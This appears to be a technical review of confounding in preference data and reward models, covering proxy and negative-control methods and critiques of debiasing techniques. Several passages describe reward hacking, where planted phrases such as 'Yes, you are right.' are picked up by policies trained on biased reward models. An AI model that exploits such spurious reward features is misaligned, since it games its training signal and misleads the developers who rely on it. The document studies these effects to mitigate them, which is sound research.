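In sequential decisions, earlier observations can serve as proxies. A doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment every hour may respond to frailty that nobody recorded and that also affects the patient's progress. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the previous observation as one proxy and the current observation as the other.

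Let Oₜ be the observation at time t, Sₜ the full state (the observation together with the hidden context) and aₜ the action. Once Sₜ and aₜ are fixed, the previous observation has no further bearing on what happens next. The tables of probabilities therefore satisfy

P(Oₜ | Oₜ₋₁, aₜ) = P(Oₜ | Sₜ, aₜ) · P(Sₜ | Oₜ₋₁, aₜ)

If these tables have inverses, the terms involving Sₜ cancel when the analyst multiplies the tables for successive steps. The remaining terms contain only recorded variables and give the expected reward of a new policy that doesn't use the hidden context.

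Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that this fails if the context is drawn afresh at every step, because the previous observation then contains no information about the current context. Their requirement for inverses is a more serious problem, because a table has an inverse only if it is square, so there must be as many possible observations as full states. In their simulation, a patient is in one of four observable conditions and has one of two hidden risk levels, so there are eight full states but only four observations. The same mismatch arises whenever the hidden context can take more than one value for each observation.

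The simulated policy earned about 1.4% more than one learned without the correction, and the model's predictions over several steps were more accurate. The theorem can't explain these gains, since its assumptions don't hold in the simulation. Combining several past observations into each proxy might provide enough categories, but the two sets would still have to meet the independence conditions.

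### A proposed design for preference data

The design below is a proposal for applying these ideas to preference data, not an established method. It is meant for datasets where the reply depended on something missing from the recorded prompt, such as an assistant's memory of the user's earlier conversations.

Suppose a developer wants to know how a long reply affects the rating, and U is whether the user wants depth. Z is a classifier's label for an earlier conversation with the same user. W is a label based on how the user rated unrelated items before the current conversation.

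Some existing datasets contain several judgements from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators completed a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons each. They judged responses to set prompts before writing their own prompts, so the early judgements could supply W. An annotator's general tendency to rate generously cancels out when they compare responses, so W would have to measure something like a taste for detail.

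PRISM is another candidate. It contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 users, according to *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that PRISM's models had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, so the dataset is poorly suited to studying length. PRISM's participants described how they wanted AI to behave, which could help a developer estimate the accuracy of the labels.

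**Z must be unrelated to the rating once length and U are fixed.** An assistant that remembers the earlier conversation may use it to choose better examples as well as a suitable length. Z would then predict the rating through the quality of the reply. Taking Z from a conversation on another service would avoid this problem, but the condition would still fail if that conversation revealed another lasting trait, such as fluency, that affects the user's ratings.

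**W must be unrelated to the current reply once U is fixed**, so the order of the ratings matters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts. Similarly, if users rated the unrelated items after the current reply, a long reply might make those items seem less detailed. In the forum, if this made W 5 percentage points less likely to be "depth" after a long reply, the estimated effect would rise from 0.10 to 0.13.

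Replacing the user with a model judge would not remove the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models' scores changed with the order of two items and with whether the model rated them together or separately. Collecting W in an earlier, separate session prevents the current reply from affecting it, but a risk remains if the assistant can see those ratings and uses them to choose a length.

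**Adjusting for U must be enough to remove confounding, and both short and long replies must occur at every level of U.** Difficult questions may receive long replies and low ratings whatever the user wants, so the developer should also record difficulty and adjust for it. If the assistant always gives long replies to users who want depth, overlap fails and better proxies won't help.

**The proxies must capture every part of U that matters.** Wanting depth and rating generously may be separate traits. If wanting depth affects only reply length and generosity affects only the rating, two-valued labels can be enough. Adjusting for generosity alone would then block the backdoor path, so Z can measure the desire for depth and W can measure generosity, provided the two traits are correlated. If users who want depth also like long replies more, both traits affect the rating. U then has four combinations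 of traits, which two-valued labels can't distinguish.

**Z and W must be unrelated once U is fixed.** This condition could fail because people want different things at different times. *CUPID* (2025) tests models on preferences that depend on context, using 252 personas with a series of sessions each. A user who wanted a detailed answer last week may want a quick one today. If the reply and the rating both depend on today's need, but Z and W both reflect the user's usual preference, the two proxies will have the same errors.

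Suppose half the forum's askers have their usual need today and the rest have a need drawn at random. If Z and W each identify the usual need with 80% accuracy and make independent errors, the two-proxy estimate is 0.30, close to the raw difference of 0.34. The estimate would be correct if the rating depended on the usual preference and only the reply's length depended on today's need.

In the first case, the odds ratio between Z and W is 4.5, the same as for the valid pair, so a developer who expected 80% accuracy would see nothing wrong. But the labels are only 65% accurate about today's need, and a valid pair with that accuracy would have an odds ratio of about 1.4. To use the check here, the developer would have to ask some users what they want in the current conversation.

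## Testing for leftover confounding with negative controls

A developer can test an adjustment by repeating the analysis on an outcome that reply length cannot influence. If long replies still appear to affect that outcome, the adjustment has missed some confounding. This test doesn't require asking anyone what they wanted.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised this test in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory experiments, where researchers leave out a key ingredient and check that the result disappears. A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment does not affect, and a negative control exposure is one that does not affect the outcome. The proxies W and Z in the two-proxy method are controls of these two kinds, but that method uses them to calculate an effect, while this test uses them to check one.

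### Flu vaccines before the flu season

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) covers 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. Vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before flu season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent, 0.56 times the risk during the season, and 0.74 times afterwards. Healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference before the season was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during it.

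When the researchers also adjusted for the diagnosis codes in people's medical records, the estimates moved further from 1, the value for no effect, in all three periods. Without the control periods, they might have taken the larger apparent benefit as a more accurate estimate.

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes injuries, which served as W in Schott's example, as a second control for the same question. Vaccinated people had 0.83 times the risk that unvaccinated people had of going to hospital with an injury.

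A control must also share the confounders of the effect under study. Injuries qualify if people who look after their health have fewer of them. A person's birth month would probably show no association with vaccination no matter how confounded the study was, so it would be a poor control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias.

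### A control outcome on the forum

Let N = 1 if an asker had given a good rating to one of the forum's in-depth guides before posting the question. The reply came later, so its length cannot affect N. Askers who want depth like the guides more:

P(N=1 | U) = 0.2 + 0.5·U

Among long replies, 80% went to depth-seekers, so N = 1 for 60% of their askers (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). For short replies the figure is 30%. Length therefore has a raw association of 0.30 with N, which it cannot have caused. The next table repeats the calculation after each adjustment.

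| Adjusted for | Estimated effect on ratings (truth 0.10) | Association with N (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Cluster that matches the asker's type 80% of the time | 0.276 | 0.22 |
| Cluster that matches the asker's type 95% of the time | 0.164 | 0.08 |
| The asker's real type, U | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cluster that matches reply length 90% of the time | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Cluster that matches the rating 90% of the time | 0.133 | 0.27 |

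The last row shows the results for the clusters that leak the rating. The estimate looked good, but the negative-control association has barely changed from 0.30 because adjusting for these clusters hardly makes the two groups of askers more alike.

The developer has to run this test with the clusters from the main analysis. Suppose the developer instead retrains the model to predict N, and the new clusters match N 90% of the time. The control association then falls to 0.12, because the new clusters leak N just as the old ones leaked the rating.

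### Candidates for reward models

Ratings that the same person gave before seeing the reply, such as N, are the most natural control outcome. They reflect a confounder that is a lasting trait, such as a taste for detail, but can miss a need that arose that day. In the earlier example where only half the askers have their usual need today, adjusting for a perfect record of their usual preference would bring the association between length and N to exactly 0, yet the estimated effect of length would still be 0.30. The test can also wrongly indicate leftover confounding if an assistant uses the earlier ratings to choose a length, because N is then associated with length even when U is fixed. For paired data, the control should be an earlier choice that reflects the suspected taste, not general generosity.

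Attributes of a reply that the rater never sees can serve as negative control exposures. For example, if the forum's writers attach private notes for the moderators, the length of a note cannot affect the rating, but it shares the confounder if writers say more about askers who want depth. The developer should compare replies of the same length, because long replies may be more likely to have notes and length itself improves ratings. The name of the server that delivered the reply is also hidden, but it probably carries no information about the asker, so the test would pass even if the ratings were badly confounded. The name of the model that wrote the reply is unsuitable because the choice of model changes the visible text, which can affect the rating.

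A later reply to the same person is another possible control exposure. Shi and colleagues describe air-pollution studies that use future pollution as a control because it cannot have caused today's asthma. If the forum's next writer responds to the asker's type as the first one did, the share of good ratings among first replies of equal length is 0.176 higher when the next reply to the asker is long. Adjusting for U would reduce this difference to 0. The control is invalid if the first rating influences the next reply, as it would with an assistant that learns from feedback.

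Pairing a response with the wrong prompt is not a negative control, because the outcome is the reward model's score, which the response can affect, and the test uses no human judgement. The test could not distinguish a reward model that adds 0.34 for length under every prompt from one that adds the correct 0.10 under every prompt, since neither model's length bonus would change when the prompt is wrong.

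The test measures how much a scorer relies on the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), reward models chose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. In one set of tests, shuffling the questions lowered average performance to 24.0, below the baseline of 24.8, while truncating them made little difference. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses under wrong, generic and paraphrased prompts. The scorer with the largest penalty for a wrong prompt was not the best at selecting helpful responses from a pool. They report the penalty only as an explanatory measurement. They point out that training on pairs doesn't determine the penalty's size, since adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores changes the penalty for an individual swap but not the Bradley-Terry loss.

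Rewriting a response to remove surface features is also a sensitivity test. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the formatting, verbosity or tone of the preferred response, then measures how much that response's lead over the other changes and whether the preference flips. A large change could mean that the reward model learned a confounded association or that people really care about the feature.

Even a comparison designed as a placebo can be invalid. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a preference model on surface features of citations and used it to judge pairs of outputs from two stages of another model's training. An unbiased judge was supposed to choose each stage about half the time, but the preference model chose the later stage 64.7% of the time. Later outputs contained more citations, so it may have been detecting a real difference. When Naboulsi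 kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 50.35%. However, Naboulsi added this restriction after the original result, and matching on the main feature the preference model used made the test easier to pass. In the study's main comparison, the same matching left 904 pairs, of which 856 were ties.

A developer who controls how the data are collected can test a negative control directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set the probability ρ that a prompt's type matches the labeller's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the type is random and the confounding disappears. One possible control is the labeller's verdict on a standard pair shown before the prompt. This verdict should be unrelated to prompt type at ρ = 0.5 and become associated with it as ρ rises. If the verdict stays unrelated, it does not share the confounder.

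### Interpreting a failed test

If the control is valid, a failed test shows that the adjustment has not removed the bias, but not how large the bias in the main estimate is. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, also warn that the test can fail because of selection or measurement error as well as confounding.

In the earlier example where a coin toss decided the length but people mostly rated replies that suited them, N would again differ by 0.30 among the rated replies. If the developer also has N for the people who left no rating, they would find a difference of 0 across all 2,000 askers. That would point to selective feedback, which needs a different remedy.

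A control can also have a confounder of its own. If people on phones get shorter replies and rarely open the guides, N will be associated with length even if phone use has no effect on how people rate replies.

### Interpreting a passed test

Passing a negative control test might mean that the adjustment worked, that the control missed a confounder, that two biases cancelled or that the sample was too small. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the analysis what will count as a null result and which direction of bias to expect.

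With 1,000 replies, a test of N at the usual 5% level would detect the association of 0.08 left after adjusting for the 95% cluster about 64% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 replies. If the askers' type affected N by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, the leftover association would be 0.016, although the bias in the rating would still be 0.064. The test would then detect the association about 8% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 32,000 replies.

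Penning de Vries and Groenwold stress that a small association with the control can accompany a large bias in the main estimate. In the forum, the asker's type affects ratings by 0.4, so the bias in the ratings is 0.8 times the association with the strong control and 4 times the association with the weak one. An observed association of exactly 0 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 to 0.07, so it would be consistent with a bias of up to about 0.05 with the strong control and 0.25 with the weak one. A developer who reports a pass should give this range as well as the p-value, and justify the assumed ratio of bias to association.

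Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that push estimates towards zero. A positive control, which has a known effect, detects these errors better. When length was random, adjusting for the rating-leaking cluster reduced the estimated effect of length from its true value of 0.10 to 0.036. A developer who already knew the true value from an experiment would have noticed the error.

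### Using controls to correct the estimate

The simplest correction subtracts the control's association from the main one. On the forum this gives 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, which is too low because the asker's type affects N more than it affects ratings. If the asker's type affected both by 0.4, subtraction would give the correct 0.10. When the control is an earlier measurement of the same outcome, economists call this method difference-in-differences.

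Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding*, extend the method to controls measured on a different scale from the outcome. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the analyst finds where each treated person's control value ranks among those of untreated people, then uses the untreated outcome with the same rank to estimate that person's outcome without treatment. The confounder must move the control and the untreated outcome in a consistent direction. Two-valued ratings have too many ties for this ranking, so the method would suit finer scores.

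A negative control exposure such as Z can supply the missing scale. With N as the outcome-side proxy, the bridge-function correction gives 0.34 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.10.

Tchetgen Tchetgen's control outcome calibration approach needs only a control outcome. It assumes that once we know how a person would have rated a given kind of reply, the control carries no further information about which kind they received. This assumption fails on the forum because a binary rating reveals too little about the asker's type. In the form Penning de Vries and Groenwold give for binary treatments and outcomes, the method estimates that −22% of askers would like long replies and 148% would like short ones. These impossible percentages reveal the problem, but a milder violation could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

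With dozens of controls, an analyst can estimate the usual size of the bias. If fifty control estimates averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimated effect of 0.276 would be within the usual range of bias. Bots and colleagues describe this method, which Schuemie and colleagues first applied with sets of 37 and 67 control exposures. It assumes that the bias in the main estimate comes from the same normal distribution as the control biases, and it makes real effects easier to miss.

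### A stroke registry with a vanishing gain

A related check changes the outcome instead of replacing it. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train a policy for choosing drugs that prevent clots. The policy was trained with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from past decisions without trying new ones. The main reward was the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6. Patients who were sicker on admission received more intensive treatment and ended up more disabled.

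Rhee first compared ways of estimating the policy's value. Reading it directly from the trained model gave gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to evaluate the policy. With fitted Q-evaluation, the policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048), and 0.0101 higher (p = 0.0002) after Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration.

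The next check was the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result. It was 18.37, which is less reassuring than it appears. Rhee's approximation depends on the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from 743 features recorded before treatment and used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward. Correcting the penalty for early deterioration in the same way, along with the disability reward, reduced the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). To find the source of the change, Rhee also corrected the disability reward alone, which gave −0.0065, so adding the deterioration correction had raised the estimate.

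The pattern was the same when the reward was disability after one year, with the gain falling from 0.0133 to −0.0004 among 35,744 patients. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes.

The study had 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.006 with the corrected disability reward, so a gain of 0.0025 could be real. But the smallest difference that matters to patients is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.007. If the evaluation method is sound, this is evidence against a useful average benefit.

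It is less clear that the correction removed confounding. The doctors' policy and the learned policy would treat the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based only on the patients' condition before treatment should change both values equally and leave the gain unchanged. The fall in the gain must have other causes, such as a different learned policy, errors in the value estimates or features that the evaluation model lacked. The corrected three-month reward also drops a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. The one-year comparison is cleaner because both versions of its final reward use only the disability score. Rhee calls the correction a stress test and does not present it as a causal remedy. The correction uses only recorded features, so unlike a negative control, it does not test for a hidden confounder.

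Rhee estimates that the correction might remove up to 27% of a real benefit. The same kind of loss occurs in the forum if the developer knows U and subtracts each asker type's average rating before comparing long and short replies. The estimated effect is then 0.064 instead of 0.10, because depth-seekers receive more long replies and their average rating already includes some of the benefit of length. To recover 0.10, the developer must also subtract each type's share of long replies from the treatment, then regress the adjusted ratings on the adjusted treatment. Rhee left out this second step because nearly all the patients received statins, which made it numerically unworkable.

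## Judging the experiments offered as proof

The evidence for the debiasing methods described so far consists of benchmark scores, not negative controls, and those scores can reflect several things besides the removal of confounding. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on held-out data from the same source | The model predicts recorded verdicts better |
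| Higher accuracy on data from a different source | The model relies less on patterns that changed |
| A gain that disappears when the developer shuffles the clusters | The content of the clusters produces the gain |
| An estimate that stays at a known effect while planted confounding grows | The method removes that kind of confounding |
| An estimate that matches people's ratings when chance decides the feature | The estimate is right for those people and replies |

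### Why accuracy can favour the wrong model

Suppose three models predict the forum's ratings from length alone. The first has learned the raw association and predicts a good rating with probability 0.72 for long replies and 0.38 for short ones. The second has the correct effect of length and predicts 0.60 and 0.50. The third ignores length and always predicts 0.55. The next table gives their mean squared errors on three test sets.

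| How writers chose lengths in the test data | Raw association (0.34) | True effect (0.10) | No effect (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 0.219 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
| By coin toss | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.248 |
| The opposite way, with long replies mostly for quick-answer askers | 0.300 | 0.257 | 0.248 |

The confounded model predicts best of the three on data from the same source. Length is a real clue to who is asking as long as the same writers choose the length, so a model that doesn't use it predicts less well. Pairwise accuracy is even less informative. The first two models both score every long reply above every short one, so they would get the same accuracy even though one model's length effect is more than three times the other's. CDPO's higher accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about confounding.

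A test set with a different pattern can mislead in the other direction. When the writers do the opposite of what they did in training, the model that ignores length scores best, even though length matters. Only the coin toss ranks the three models correctly. Gains under distribution shift, such as CausalDPO's, can therefore come from a correct adjustment or from suppressing a feature too much.

Ordinary regularisation can also produce the same result as an adjustment. A penalty on large coefficients that happens to shrink the slope from 0.34 to 0.10 produces the second model without using any information about the askers. Because the two models are identical, no test set can distinguish them, but retraining can distinguish the methods. If the developer retrains with both methods on data where a coin toss decided the length, the backdoor formula still gives a slope of 0.10, while the same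 penalty shrinks the slope to about 0.03.

### Comparisons that isolate the clusters

To test whether learned clusters help, a developer can keep their sizes and reassign the labels to records at random. With the forum's 80% cluster, the adjusted estimate is 0.276 before shuffling and 0.34 afterwards. If a method's gain remains after shuffling, it came from something else, such as the penalty or the extra training. Randomly generated clusters serve the same purpose. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test by replacing their dictionary of image backgrounds with random vectors.

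Shuffling does not detect leaks. The cluster that copies the rating gives an estimate of 0.133, and shuffling it returns the estimate to 0.34, so the cluster would appear to be useful. A developer who has the true context labels, at least for a sample of askers, can use them to set a target. Adjusting for the real type gives 0.10, and a learned cluster that lowers the estimate below that is suspicious. A cluster that agrees with the rating 95% of the time gives 0.072, which is lower than any partial record of the asker's type would give in this forum.

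The comparison with true labels should use the estimated effect rather than accuracy. A model given information about what the asker wants will predict ratings better even if reply length was assigned at random, when there is no confounding of length's effect to remove. Extra data can also improve results without removing confounding, so a method that adds training examples needs a baseline with the same number of extra ordinary examples.

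### Planted confounding

The HH-RLHF experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar comes closest to the fourth kind of evidence, because they controlled how strongly the labeller's objective determined the type of prompt. They used a version of the dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so every prompt had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This let them test what a labeller focused on helpfulness would prefer on a prompt written to provoke harm.

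The experiments used six training sets of 30,000 examples each, and each model was trained five times on each set. The ordinary model receives the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model learns one representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring network for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the representation, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail. The table shows test accuracy for four of the six sets. A prompt counts as matching if its type fits the labeller's objective.

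| Matching prompts in training | Ordinary, matching test prompts | Ordinary, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.9% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The ordinary model's accuracy on matching prompts rose as the confounding got stronger, while its accuracy on mismatched prompts fell. A developer with only matching test data would have concluded that the most confounded training set was among the best.

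The adversarial model's lead over the ordinary model is, alone, weak evidence that it removed confounding. The lead is 4.6 points at 80%, but it is already 3.7 points at 50%, where there is no confounding to remove. The adversarial training itself adds 0.8 points to the two-headed model at 50% and 2.7 at 80%, and that increase of about two points is what supports a claim about confounding. At 100% the training adds nothing, because overlap has failed.

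All three models received the labeller's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users' objectives are not directly observable, and suggest inferring them from users' stated reasons, demographics or past interactions. Their experiment measures the harm from confounding and how much different designs limit it when the confounder is recorded, but it does not test a learned proxy. To test one with the same data, a researcher could hide the objective, supply clusters in its place, and compare the results with those from shuffled clusters and the true objectives at each level of confounding.

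Instead of planting a hidden variable, other papers plant a phrase in the text. *RRM*, described below, adds "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. The verdict determines which responses can get the phrase, so the two have no common cause, and the phrase's true effect on quality is zero. A method that removes the influence of every surface feature would pass this test but fail on the forum, where the correct effect of length is 0.10.

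### Training on swapped and edited responses

Editing replies is one way to avoid the hidden confounder. Suppose the forum's developer makes a long and a short version of each reply and tosses a coin to decide which one the asker sees. The writer's knowledge of the asker no longer determines the length, so the difference in ratings is 0.10, and nobody needs to know U. This assumes that the edits change only the length. The methods below also use altered text, but they assign the new labels by rule instead of collecting new ratings from people.

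The earliest of them, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), moves responses between prompts without editing their text. If only one response in a new pair belongs to the prompt, it is labeled the winner. If neither does, the pair is labeled a tie. Since a bold heading or a stock phrase is equally common on both sides of these pairs, it should no longer help the model pick the winner. The method expanded a dataset of about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

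Liu and colleagues argue that training on the expanded data removes the effect of features that don't depend on the prompt. But the original pairs remain in the data with their original labels, so a flexible model could learn to ignore length under the wrong prompt and still add 0.34 for it under the right one. The ties express the idea most directly, but they made little difference. Without them, the final language model's length-corrected win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its score on another benchmark was slightly higher.

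CROME, introduced by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds edited answers to the training data. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Because an improved answer may also be longer, these pairs alone could teach the reward model to favor longer answers. CROME therefore also places the same pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. It keeps only the new pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

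| Reward model (Gemma-2-9B, comparing pairs) | RewardBench average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME was also more accurate than RRM under 21 of 23 types of changes to the test inputs that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. This is better evidence of robustness than the RewardBench average, since a reliable reward model should rank responses the same way when the meaning stays the same.

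The gains could still come from extra labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the qualities and wrote the edits, so the reward model may have learned to copy how Gemini rates safety and reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, and the average was still 85.2%. That reduces the concern, but Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the model they were training. A baseline trained on the same number of unedited pairs, labelled by the same model, would separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the extra labels.

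The theorem that CROME can recover the true qualities despite many accidental features assumes that changing a quality does not change an accidental feature. An edit that makes an answer clearer and therefore longer breaks this assumption, and CROME then depends on the training pairs labeled as ties.

### Editing for length

In the forum, the feature of interest is length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) edited responses to change either their length or their meaning while keeping the other the same. For example, they added or deleted filler to change the length, or removed a detail to change the meaning. They made about 945,000 edits to a sample of 50,000 pairs in which people had preferred the longer response.

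To find length bias, they discarded the human labels and used a small reward model to choose between the responses. They then changed the length of one response at a time and called a pair biased if more than half of these changes reversed the model's choice. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. They trained on the edited pairs that had reversed the choice, with the new winner as the label, and on additional pairs in which a response beats an equally long version with worse content.

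| Reward model | Picks the preferred response when it is much shorter | RewardBench average | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24.9% | 48.6% | 71.8% |
| After | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.1% |

The retrained model scores close to 50% on all three tests, which is what random guessing would score because each test has two options. It clearly prefers long responses less strongly than before, and the first column of results looks like a large improvement, but it lost most of its skill on chat questions. A model that had stopped using length and learned nothing about content would produce similar scores. The new labels might be one cause, because they record what a weak reward model prefers when the lengths match, rather than what people prefer.

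Kim and colleagues also trained language models with the two reward models. With the retrained reward model, the length-corrected win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, while responses became about 45% shorter. The retrained reward model therefore helped somewhat in practice, but much of the gain in the corrected win rate comes from shorter responses.

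### Correcting for imperfect edits

All of these methods depend on the edit changing only what the developer intended. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel. They asked a language model to change only the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel, but the model also corrected the typos. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

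RATE rewrites the text a second time, back to its original state on the chosen attribute. The second rewrite begins with a vowel again, has no typos, and also scores −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds the correct effect, zero. For a long reply on the forum, the comparison would be

score(reply shortened, then lengthened again) − score(reply shortened)

For a short reply, the developer lengthens first and then shortens. The average over all replies is the estimate.

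This estimate is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the attribute. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, but changing length may not. If lengthening a reply tends to add a worked example worth 0.05 to the score, and shortening tends to remove it, RATE would estimate the effect of length at 0.15 when length itself adds only 0.10.

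Reber and colleagues tested the correction by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more, the single-rewrite estimate and the raw comparison moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In a second test, they made length correlate with positive sentiment and measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero but drifted as the correlation grew. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

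Researchers can use RATE to check claims about debiasing. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller than the raw comparison suggested, and the new model might have started to penalise complexity. On the forum, RATE could show that a debiased reward model now adds 0.05 for length instead of 0.34, but not that 0.10 was the right amount, because that depends on the askers.

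### Measuring the biases that judges share

Developers also use edits to combine the scores of several model judges. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that the scores alone may not be enough to separate quality from a bias the judges share. In their example, the scores have the form

x = u·q + v·c

where x lists the judges' scores, q is quality and c is the shared bias. The lists u and v give each judge's response to the two factors. If q and c are independent with the same normal distribution, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, exchanging the two factors leaves the distribution of scores the same. No amount of data can then show which factor is quality. CARE, on which Shin and Sala also worked, deals with this kind of ambiguity by assuming, for instance, that quality is the strongest factor.

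VoirDire uses edits instead. It changes the formatting, wordiness or order of the responses while trying to keep their quality the same, and every judge scores both versions. If Δ is the list of changes in the judges' scores, the average of ΔΔᵀ is a matrix G that records which judges move, and which move together. The method then corrects each list of scores:

corrected x = x − α · Gx / λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose adding headings raises one judge's scores by 2 points and leaves another's unchanged. With α = 0.5, the correction halves the first judge's scores and does not alter the second's. Finally, VoirDire chooses weights for the judges that make the combined score vary a lot between responses but little between a response and its edited version.

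VoirDire was tested on the same kinds of tasks as CARE, with 11 or 20 judges. It had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks and the highest accuracy on five of the six others. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.508, compared with 0.694 for CARE-SVD. With 32 edited pairs of each kind, the average improvement over the best competing method was 7.4% on scoring tasks and 2.2 percentage points on the others. Shin and Sala used a validation set to choose the kinds of edit and tune the settings, which may account for part of the gain.

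A more direct test measured how far the combined score moved when a rewrite added rich formatting or references. VoirDire's score moved by 0.30 points for formatting and 0.23 for references, compared with 0.42 and 0.29 for CARE-SVD. Calibrating on related edits, such as numbered lists or icons, instead of the original formatting kept between 60% and 103% of the benefit, so a developer may not have to think of every variant of a bias. But VoirDire treats every score change caused by its edits as bias, so if headings make an answer easier to use, it will discount a real improvement.

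### Constraining the representation

Some methods restrict what the reward model can use instead of changing the text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use the same kind of penalty as CausalDPO, maximum mean discrepancy, but apply it to a feature the developer has named and measured. For length, they sort responses into bins and penalise differences between the bins in the distribution of the model's outputs. They note that a reward model unaffected by length must have the same output distribution in every bin, but that a model can meet this condition and still be affected by length.

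One experiment added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the correct response in 80% of pairs and to the incorrect response in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, a language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this share to 62.6%. A second version, which compares preferred responses only with each other and rejected responses only with each other, reduced it to 19.8%.

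The planted correlation explains why the second version might work better. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are correct, compared with 20% of those without it. A perfect judge of correctness would therefore give higher average scores to responses with the phrase, and the first penalty would count this difference against it. Within the preferred responses, the perfect judge's scores show no such difference, so the second penalty doesn't affect it. On film reviews where mentions of music correlated with sentiment, however, the second version reduced the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9 but lowered accuracy on reviews that mention music from 74.0% to 55.7%. The first version raised that accuracy to 88.4% and left a bias of 9.5.

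The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* doesn't require a named bias. It divides the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. An adversarial network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. A loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, and a penalty limits how much information each part can carry.

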